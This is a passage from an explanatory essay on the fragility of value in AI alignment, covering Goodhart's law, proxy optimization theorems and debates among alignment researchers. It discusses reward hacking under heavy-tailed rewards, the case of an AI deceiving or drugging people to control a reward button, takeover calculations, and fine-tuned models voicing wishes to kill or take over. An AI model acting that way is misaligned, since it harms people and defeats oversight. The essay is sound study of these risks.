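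This version depends less on fragility. Carlsmith observes that a gun isn't hard to aim just because it can shoot at many different targets. One may miss because the target is tiny, which is the fragility claim, or because one's aim is terrible, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's point about training. If they are right about training, a system could be very dangerous even if human values tolerated moderate errors. Fragility matters most if training works fairly well, because someone then has to decide whether that is good enough.

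### Time to correct mistakes

A slightly wrong goal does lasting damage only if nobody corrects it. Grace thinks the traditional argument assumes that an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems instead gradually take on a larger role in the world's institutions, and people can still modify or replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the systems' goals faster than the systems gain influence.

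How much harm AI systems do depends on how quickly people correct errors in the systems' goals relative to how quickly the systems gain influence. Suppose that AI influence doubles every year and that harm is proportional to influence multiplied by the remaining error. If people remove half of the error each year, the harm stays constant. If they remove only a third, it grows by a third every year.

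Grace points out that the world already contains many powerful processes that do not share broad human values, such as corporations and political competition. Law and social pressure keep them roughly in check. She finds this alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI systems would be worse, and she thinks they might help. She adds that by the time AI systems made most decisions, their values might be good enough for people to recognize the result as a wonderful future, though not the best possible.

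Grace acknowledges that these are guesses about the sizes of opposing effects. Institutions have had centuries to learn how to restrain companies, and companies consist of people who share most human values. Neither advantage automatically applies to AI systems.

Byrnes suggests a way to keep correction possible even if AI systems improve very quickly. An AI system that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. Developers would have to get that one attitude right, and could fix other mistakes later. As Turner notes, this is compatible with Yudkowsky's essay. People would still direct the future through the AI system, so the future would still inherit their values. But if the system's idea of "permission" were wrong, it might obtain consent by deception or pressure, so developers would still have to get at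 least part of its goals right at the first attempt.

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that human values have already changed greatly over time without collapsing, so they seem fairly robust. He was replying to what he called the "Scary Idea". In an essay republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he defined it as the view that anyone who succeeded in building advanced general AI would be highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race.

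History shows that people can live good lives without sharing exactly their ancestors' morals. But the people whose values changed were all still conscious and could still get bored, and most cared whether their friends were real. None of the changes removed the components in Yudkowsky's cases, and nobody had the power to rearrange the world around a single goal. Also, the people who judge that no collapse occurred hold the new values themselves. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, that many past societies would be aghast at the modern loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtues.

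### How hard the system optimizes

Carlsmith includes intense optimization in his definition because similar values usually recommend similar actions in ordinary life. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Any line will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but at the extreme a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever.

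Alignment writers call the general argument "extremal Goodhart". Suppose an AI system's goal correlates with human values across familiar outcomes, so that outcomes that score well on one usually score well on the other. A powerful system searches a far larger set of outcomes. If the correlation fails there, the outcome that scores highest on the system's goal is no better by human standards than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter has almost no value. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because two goals can also agree at the extreme, so it needs an account of when and why the correlation fails. For example, a person who wants as many happy people as possible and a person who also wants a statue in Oxford would choose nearly the same universe.

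Carlsmith considers an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has somewhat odd ideas of what these words mean. In everyday work it might behave almost exactly as its makers intended. Its odd ideas would be much more likely to matter if it searched for the most "helpful" universe physically possible. Examples about paperclips can make such strong optimization seem unnecessary for a bad outcome, because a paperclip maker's values are more than slightly different from ours. Even a paperclip maker that optimizes only weakly produces little that people value, and people who pursue human values produce few paperclips.

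It is uncertain whether real systems would search that hard. The paperclip example gives the machine a goal with no upper limit, no end date and no constraints on how the machine achieves it. A different machine might achieve 99% of its goal with few resources, or might follow certain rules whatever the benefit of breaking them. Researchers have also looked for ways to build capable systems that optimize only mildly. Carlsmith raises the objection that a less optimized future sounds like a worse one. It would be worse if the goal were exactly right, but mild optimization may preserve much of what a slightly wrong goal leaves out.

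### Whether many agents would help

Many people feel safer imagining a future with many AI systems than one with a single ruler. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If the systems divided the universe and each optimized its own region, one region could be filled with paperclips and others with staples or drawing pins. If they bargained and agreed on a joint goal, they might behave like one agent whose values were still slightly wrong. Adding more systems with wrong goals does not make it likely that at least one will have exactly the right values.

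Competition could also prevent any one system from optimizing to the limit. Perhaps each would have to settle for 90% of what it could get, and the damage comes only from pursuing the last 10%. Carlsmith can't think of a convincing example, because the most an agent can get always depends on its situation, including its rivals. An agent with strong rivals can still optimize hard for whatever remains within its reach.

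A reader of Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* replied that population growth also adds agents whose values differ from one's own. Each person's share of power falls, but it seems unlikely that someone alive today would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that every additional agent with different values makes one worse off. The reader conceded that AI systems could be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Additional people usually benefit others by trading and cooperating, but that benefit could disappear if AI systems became so powerful that humans had nothing to offer them. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need at least enough power to protect those values, though they need not control everything.

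Fragility could also affect whether an AI system tries to seize power. A system with slightly different values might find a future optimized by humans almost worthless. Suppose it rates a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it rates the human-optimized future at 0.99, it gains by attempting a takeover only when the chance of success is above 99%, but if it rates that future at 0.01, any chance above 1% is enough. When success is practically certain, even a system that rates the human-optimized future highly has something to gain, so fragility adds little to the argument that a system in that position would take over.

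### Differences between people

If slightly different values are enough to ruin the future, the argument also applies to differences between humans. Carlsmith finds nothing in extremal Goodhart that sets a minimum size for the difference. Classical and negative utilitarians may read the same blogs and give to the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define perfect happiness slightly differently and regard each other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Egoists face a simpler version of the problem because each wants good things for themselves.

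Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would make a person distrust everyone else, and even their own future self. Reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little, so they could trust only their present self to run the universe. Carlsmith calls this refusal to trust any power with different values a deeper "atheism". He doesn't hold the view, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better universe than a paperclip maximizer.

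One can avoid the conclusion by claiming that people's values would become similar enough if they reflected on them, but this claim needs evidence, since people may resolve their inner conflicts in different ways. One can also avoid it by denying that small differences in values always lead to very different futures under strong optimization, but someone who denies this for humans needs a reason to assert it for AI systems.

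Yudkowsky's original argument gives at least a partial reason to trust other people more than an AI system. It concerns missing components of value. Almost all humans have some version of boredom and some interest in reality, though they give them different weights, while an AI system might lack them entirely. Trusting people more is consistent if the danger comes from such omissions, but harder to defend if any small difference in values is dangerous, as the extremal Goodhart argument suggests.

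Carlsmith also argues that people have always had different values and have managed to live together partly by making sure nobody can impose their ideal universe on everyone else. This suggests that the alignment problem is as much about the balance of power as about values. This offers limited comfort, since AI may destroy the existing balance.

### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a very good future is a narrow target even if humanity survives and becomes rich. They ask how often society would reach such a future without a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about.

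They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a future that goes better than 99.99% of the possibilities counts as 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, which means that having it for certain is better than a 50-50 gamble between extinction and a future worth 1.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people at any time, free to live almost as they wish. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would surely choose this utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their essay, they agree that intuition strongly favours the utopia but conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

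One reason is that even a contented society might have a serious moral flaw. Suppose it contains huge numbers of conscious digital beings. If people own them like software, these beings may live much worse lives than they could. If they have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they may soon control society, which would be a disaster on views where human values are especially important. The dispute over whether only pleasure matters raises the same difficulty, since the two sides would want very different universes. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

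*Better Futures* suggests that value may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. For example, the average of the six scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. In a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half of that.

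These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, nearly 70% of futures would reach half the value of the 99.9th percentile. The factors may also rise and fall together, because a society wise enough to treat digital beings well may be wise about other things. If the factors were still multiplied but were always equal, the share of futures reaching the halfway mark would rise to about 13%. The model can't be evidence that a single bad factor can ruin a future, because that is one of its assumptions.

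Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on multiplication. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilization confined to the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Most resources must also go to whatever produces the most value, and they expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones.

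Even if value has an upper limit, one good civilization may not be enough for a mostly great future. That depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose a person puts separate limits on the value of good things and the badness of bad things, and thinks one star system of utopia gets halfway to the upper limit. A star system of equally bad things would then get halfway to the lower limit. In a civilization across all reachable stars, one star system is about one part in 10^22. If that part is bad, the future can't be mostly great, however good the rest is.

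The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes a great future much easier to reach. But it also has the strange implication that a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one small utopia would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that views that make a near-ideal future easy to reach are unlikely to be correct.

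*Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, a reply to the series, objects that the multiplication model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If humanity spread suffering wild animals across the universe, for example, that future should have negative value, but the factors in the model never go below 0. If such futures are included, giving humanity more power could make things worse on average.

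A future with only a small fraction of the best possible future's value may still be wonderful. A comment made on the authors' behalf in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such a future as barren or hollow. Their claim therefore differs importantly from Yudkowsky's. He predicts a future whose loss nobody would mourn, while a common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best possible future and still be better than anything in history.

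A reader of the summary doubted that the question has much practical importance now, arguing that if developers solve alignment and well-intentioned people control the result, those people can take their time working out what is best. One author replied that the questions do matter but the work is exploratory. The reader's plan also depends on those people keeping their options open, and *No Easy Eutopia* lists a generation locking in its unexamined values among the mistakes that could lose most of the future's value.

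## When a slightly wrong goal loses everything

### Dividing 100 units between two goods

The argument from extremal Goodhart needs an account of when a goal that resembles human values stops agreeing with them. For example, suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y. If true value is √x + √y, each good is worth having without the other, and extra units add less and less, as may be the case with novels and music. If true value is √(xy), either good is worthless without the other, like food and water. The machine ignores true value and maximizes a proxy.

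| True value | Proxy | Split the machine chooses (x/y) | True value of that split | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | x | 100/0 | 10 | 14.1 |
| √(xy) | x | 100/0 | 0 | 50 |
| √(xy) | x^0.6 · y^0.4 | 60/40 | 49.0 | 50 |
| √(xy) | 0.51x + 0.49y | 100/0 | 0 | 50 |

Leaving out y loses 29% of the value if the goods add up, but all of it if they multiply. If the goods were interchangeable, so that true value was x + y, leaving out y would lose nothing.

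Giving y the wrong weight is a different error from leaving it out, and the resulting loss depends on the form of the proxy. The correct weights are equal, but the 0.6/0.4 proxy loses only 2%, while the 0.51/0.49 proxy loses everything even though its weights are closer to correct. The 0.51/0.49 proxy always scores a unit of x slightly higher than a unit of y, however little y is left, so the machine keeps trading y for x until no y remains. Under the 0.6/0.4 proxy, y becomes more valuable as it runs out, so the machine stops trading at 60/40. Fragility therefore depends on both the true goal and the proxy, not on human values alone.

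The strength of optimization matters too. A completely random split has an average true value of 39. Suppose the machine picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of all splits instead of taking the very best. With the 0.51/0.49 proxy, the average falls to about 20, and picking from the best hundredth lowers it to about 7. With the 0.6/0.4 proxy, picking from the best tenth raises the average to about 49.

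*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues, who divide errors in proxy goals into three kinds. The proxy can give the wrong weights, measure a different quantity from the intended one (an "ontological" error), or measure the right quantity over too narrow a domain (a "scope" error). The paper itself proposes training a system against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true goal. In the two-goods example, a machine that considered both "x" and "y" as possible goals, and maximized the lower of the two scores, would choose the ideal 50/50 split. This works only if y is among the candidates.

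### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Schools provide examples of each. Pupils with the highest marks were partly lucky, so as a group they are less able than their marks suggest (regressional). Pupils who study longer usually understand more, but one who studied 22 hours a day would be too tired to learn much (extremal). A teacher who hands out the answers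 raises marks without raising understanding (causal). Pupils who know how the examiner awards marks may learn tricks that raise their marks (adversarial).

The two-goods example can also show the extremal form, which the general argument for fragility relies on. Suppose true value is √(xy), but x has always been scarce, so people have only seen splits with 10 to 40 units of x. Over that range, true value rises with x from 30 to 49, so "more x" looks like an excellent goal. It stays a good goal up to 50 units. Each unit after that lowers true value, and people have seen nothing that would lead them to expect this.

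### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that leaving things people value out of an AI's goal can be disastrous under fairly general conditions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a physical limit prevents them from having unlimited amounts of everything. The designer can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, which then raises its score on those forever.

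If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise its score. The case of √x + √y shows that this need not be terrible. But under the main theorem, the robot will eventually push the world's value down to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designer listed. The theorem holds exactly when going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

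This usually happens because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of a listed attribute is worth less to people than the last, while the omitted attributes are still being sacrificed. The loss can be large even when the attributes are added rather than multiplied. In the table, the sum √x + √y lost only 29% because y couldn't fall below zero, but a sum can fall much further if it includes something like the state of the climate, which can go from good to very bad.

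Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy weights revenue and engagement equally and the other two fall to zero, the total is 14.1, a loss of less than a third. The theorem's much worse outcomes therefore depend on attributes that can fall well below zero.

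Some of the assumptions are more realistic than others. Designers do leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's goal to a legal contract, which almost never covers every circumstance because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write. A limit on resources is also realistic for a system powerful enough to reach it. Weaker systems often operate far below the limit, where several attributes can improve together.

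The need for a low floor is harder to assess. Many attributes have a natural minimum, and laws can sometimes impose one. If the machine in the two-goods example had to leave at least 5 units of y, the proxy "x" would yield 21.8 out of 50 instead of 0. But some natural minimums are themselves catastrophic, such as zero people alive.

The least realistic assumption, at least for present systems, is that the goal never changes. Parties to a contract similarly often leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or have a court fill them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one remedy that works even with a fixed goal, which is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about.

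Another remedy is for a person to update the goal at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next update. If it might do that, the best plan is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can list the attributes that currently matter most and expect things to improve for a while. Suppose true value is √x + √y and the world starts at x = 20 and y = 80, where true value is 13.4. The person tells the robot to increase x, then stops it when x and y are both 50 and true value has reached 14.1. If the robot continued until x = 100 and y = 0, true value would fall to 10.

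In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the robot gives up some of the attribute that matters least at the margin to gain more of the one that matters most, and leaves the rest unchanged. For this to work, the person must know which attributes these are, and the robot must neither interfere with the updates nor change the world faster than the person can react. Correcting a powerful AI system in general requires much the same conditions.

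### Goals that leave nothing out

According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Neth objected this year that a realistic proxy might depend on every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which catastrophic proxies of that kind also exist. The 0.51/0.49 proxy is a simple example.

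They also ask how accurate training must be to exclude a catastrophic goal. A goal is catastrophic if human value approaches its minimum as optimization increases. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which allow four configurations. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The machine's goal matches the first three values but gives the crash a score of 1. In one version of their model, a machine of power k starts with equal probabilities for the configurations, multiplies each by e^(k × score), then rescales them to add up to 1. The chance of a crash rises from 25% when k is 0 to 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and over 99% when k is 50.

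If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic goal is possible once training permits an error about even one state. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so even 99.9999% accuracy would not rule out a catastrophic goal. If people regard a tenth of all states as perfect, a catastrophic goal is possible only when training permits errors about more than a tenth of the states, because the goal must rate every perfect state too low and a terrible state too high. In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic goals exist however strict the test is.

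These theorems are about whether a catastrophic goal exists, not about how likely training is to produce one. They are more worrying if something pushes errors towards where they do the most harm than if errors fall at random, since most single errors would not give a terrible state the highest score. Cross and colleagues use the results to argue for limiting optimization, for instance with "quantilizers", systems that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options, like the machine that chose from the best tenth of splits.

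Accuracy on every available option does guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if a proxy is within ε of the true value on every option, the machine's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because the proxy can undervalue the best option by at most ε and overvalue the chosen one by at most ε. The x^0.6 · y^0.4 proxy is always within about 7.5 of √(xy), so the loss can be at most about 15, and the actual loss is 1. The guarantee requires a small error even on options that only a very capable system would find, which tests on familiar cases can't establish.

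A proof that a proxy can mislead doesn't show that it will do much harm. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "hackable" if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main results. If the set of policies is large enough, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true goal. On finite sets, with a minor technical exception, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't tell us whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or catastrophic. The x^0.6 · y^0.4 proxy is hackable because it ranks 60/40 above the better 50/50, but the loss is only 2%, which few people would call a disaster.

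### Errors with heavy tails

Another line of theory treats a proxy's score as true value plus an error. Whether value or error is responsible for the highest scores depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if two strangers have a combined wealth of £1 billion, one is probably very rich and the other has ordinary savings. Height has a light tail, while wealth has a heavy one, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

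Proxies behave similarly. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true value and error, which follow independent bell curves centered on zero with standard deviations of 2 and 1. An option that scores 10 then has an average true value of 8, so choosing high-scoring options works well. But if the errors have a much heavier tail than true value, an option with an extremely high score almost certainly has a huge error and an ordinary true value.

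El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how selective one can be before the proxy stops helping. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.99 and the errors follow a bell curve, their formula suggests that the proxy remains informative until one selects roughly the best option in 50 billion. With the same correlation, if true value is bounded and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Past that point, true value falls until it is no better than under random choice. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes almost perfect under extreme selection.

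Most of these results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop this assumption and construct a case where worse options have heavier-tailed errors, though the errors still average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. In this case, true value falls without limit as the score rises.

They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a real satisfaction score of 986, while the best version has a real score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that choosing the version with the highest measured score can lose 98% of the satisfaction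 the best version would provide, even when the measure correlates strongly with satisfaction.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply the idea to RLHF. Developers usually penalize the trained model for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output. They hope that a model close to the original can't exploit errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no penalty.

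For example, suppose the original model has a one in a trillion chance of producing an output that scores a million. A new model that behaves identically, except that it produces such an output once in a thousand responses, raises the average score by about 1,000 with a KL divergence of about 0.02. The other 999 responses are no better than before, so users gain nothing. If the chance of a score fell exponentially as the score rose, such an output would be so improbable under the original model that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1,000. The proof shows that models like the new one exist when scores are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them.

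If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value indefinitely. This can fail if the errors depend on true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve around zero, and the proxy is exact except for options between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet nearly all the highest scores go to these middling options, because errors inflate only their scores.

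Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one's scores roughly followed a bell curve, and scores for random text showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but require a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails. Because over-optimization has been measured in reward models anyway, they suspect that the errors depend on true value. Future rewards may also have heavier tails. For example, the natural reward for a trading system is profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the system would then get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

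How errors relate to true value can matter more than how heavy the errors' tail is. A later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), drops the assumption that the two are independent. If true value and error jointly follow bell curves and true value varies more, optimizing the proxy still raises true value without limit. In a heavy-tailed case where large errors accompany low true value, a lighter tail makes the loss faster. When the score threshold rises tenfold, true value falls a hundredfold if the tail's exponent is 3 and ten-thousandfold if it is 5, which is the lighter tail.

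The failure of the KL penalty may also be avoidable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes rare extreme outputs more heavily. This keeps the score from inflating without limit for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws.

If true value rises and then falls as optimization increases, developers might try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true value has at most one turning point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for a different error distribution suggested that true value rises, falls and then rises again, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Either way, finding the peak requires a way to measure true value independently of the proxy.

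### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect fragility with complexity. They consider a very capable system that maximizes a fixed goal about outcomes, in a world where the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing. Under their conditions, a designer would have to supply a prohibitively large amount of information to make the goal safe. The result applies equally to goals people write out and goals a system learns from human choices. A learned goal can't contain more information about people's preferences than the record of those choices does.

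Marklund and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two levels. The higher level is what results from a robot with a random, untrained controller, which falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless. The lower level is what results from a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random goal. It rearranges the world in whatever way scores highest, and the result is probably worthless to people. Serious damage takes competence, and a badly trained program for managing an electricity grid might be unable to get a single change accepted.

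In the model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, for the same reason that "more x" was a good goal up to 50 units. The model assumes that most outcomes are nearly worthless, so it can't be evidence for that part of the fragility claim. It also covers only goals based on outcomes, not the goal of imitating human actions, though a system that learns to imitate has less reason to discover things people don't already know how to do.

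## Whether machine learning gets around the complexity

Grace was optimistic in 2019 because she thought trained systems make different mistakes from people who describe things in words. Someone describing a face may forget to mention nostrils, which she compares to forgetting to tell a machine that consciousness is good. A model trained on photographs doesn't leave out nostrils. The faces it produces are imperfect, but most of the time people would still find them very facelike. If systems learn values the way they learn faces, they may get every component slightly wrong but omit none. Yudkowsky's examples of minds without boredom or consciousness would then be poor guides to what happens.

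The comparison works best for typical cases. A model that generates faces produces images like those in its training data, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can end in a pattern that nobody would take for a face. One commenter on Grace's essay had a similar worry that a maximizing system would find and exploit the bugs in its own model of human morality.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether a trained system represents human values accurately, whether it acts on them, and whether the representation stays accurate when something searches for the outcomes that score highest on it.

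### A dispute about smiles

Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky already mixed these questions together in an argument in the 2000s. In 2001 Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed that a superintelligent machine should learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, with that recognition as its reward. Yudkowsky asked whether the machine might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with tiny pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. He argued that a machine that powerful would recognize human expressions better than people do, so the pictures would not fool it.

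In *Magical Categories*, his 2008 answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell a real smile from a picture of one. The difficulty was whether the picture should count as a smile. Hibbard says it should not, because he knows what he wants the machine to do, but someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. The training examples fit both ideas of a smile equally well unless they include a case that separates them. Yudkowsky added that a machine able to distinguish smiles from happiness makes Hibbard's plan worse, since it would go on producing whatever earned the reward.

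Hibbard's confidence about recognition now looks justified, because a current chatbot can explain why nobody wants a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. But that knowledge does not help if training has given the system a different goal.

### Barnett's argument and the reply

Matthew Barnett, another contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2023 that language models should change people's minds about specification. His essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concerns what researchers at Yudkowsky's institute called the value identification problem, which is how to construct a function that separates valuable outcomes from the rest accurately enough for a machine to optimize it safely. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that developers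 would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

Barnett argued that a system might understand human values but lie about them or say nothing, which would make its understanding inaccessible. If a system states its judgments openly, developers can use them to train another system. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone at the institute had expected machines to misunderstand them.

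Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply, in Barnett's admittedly rough summary, that the hard part was always making a system care. Soares has written that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, not in choosing the target. In a 2024 exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky said that people can connect a function to an AI system only through some physical device. If the device is a person pressing a reward button, a capable system may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett answered that people can probably keep control of the supervision, because judging an output is usually easier than producing it and they can use tools that have no goals of their own to help them check.

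They also disagree about how much the complexity of values adds to the difficulty. If developers had no influence over which goal a system ends up with, they would almost certainly miss human values even if those took only 50 bits to write down, because there are about a quadrillion goals of that length. If developers could make a system pursue any function they can point to, complexity would matter little, because "maximize the output of this function" is a short goal even when the function is enormous. Complexity makes the most difference between these extremes, where training gives developers some influence and otherwise favours simple goals.

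A learned function that makes good moral judgments doesn't show that human values have a short description. One reader of Barnett's essay estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome, which would make GPT-4 several hundred gigabytes. Most of that has nothing to do with morality, so it is only an upper limit on the length of a description that would allow moral judgments about as good as GPT-4's. Barnett says the main lesson of the complexity claim is that developers should have a machine learn values instead of programming them in.

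### What the early texts said

The early texts support part of each side's account. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fiction about AI, and the first difficulty he named was everything that Mickey's instruction had left out. He treated choosing the objective and making a system maximize it as separate tasks that both needed work. Barnett is therefore right that the institute once regarded specification as a hard problem in itself.

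But the institute's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, also says that a system able to work out the intended goals is not enough, because developers must build it to pursue them. The same passage suggests that a system might learn values from data, just as it can learn to identify cats in pictures even though programming a rule to do so is implausibly difficult.

The institute's researchers seem to have been wrong about the order in which AI abilities would develop. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI systems to handle language so well before they could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, a machine that could help developers specify human values would have arrived too late to be useful. Developers can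 now consult such a machine while it is still weak enough to control, which is progress on specifying those values.

### Training a model to do one bad thing

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" are relevant to both what models represent and how they act. They also test Yudkowsky's prediction that good behaviour on some moral problems may not carry over to very different ones, but they do so using bad behaviour. Researchers train a model to do something bad on one kind of problem and look at how it behaves on others.

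In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

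Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice did not cause misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

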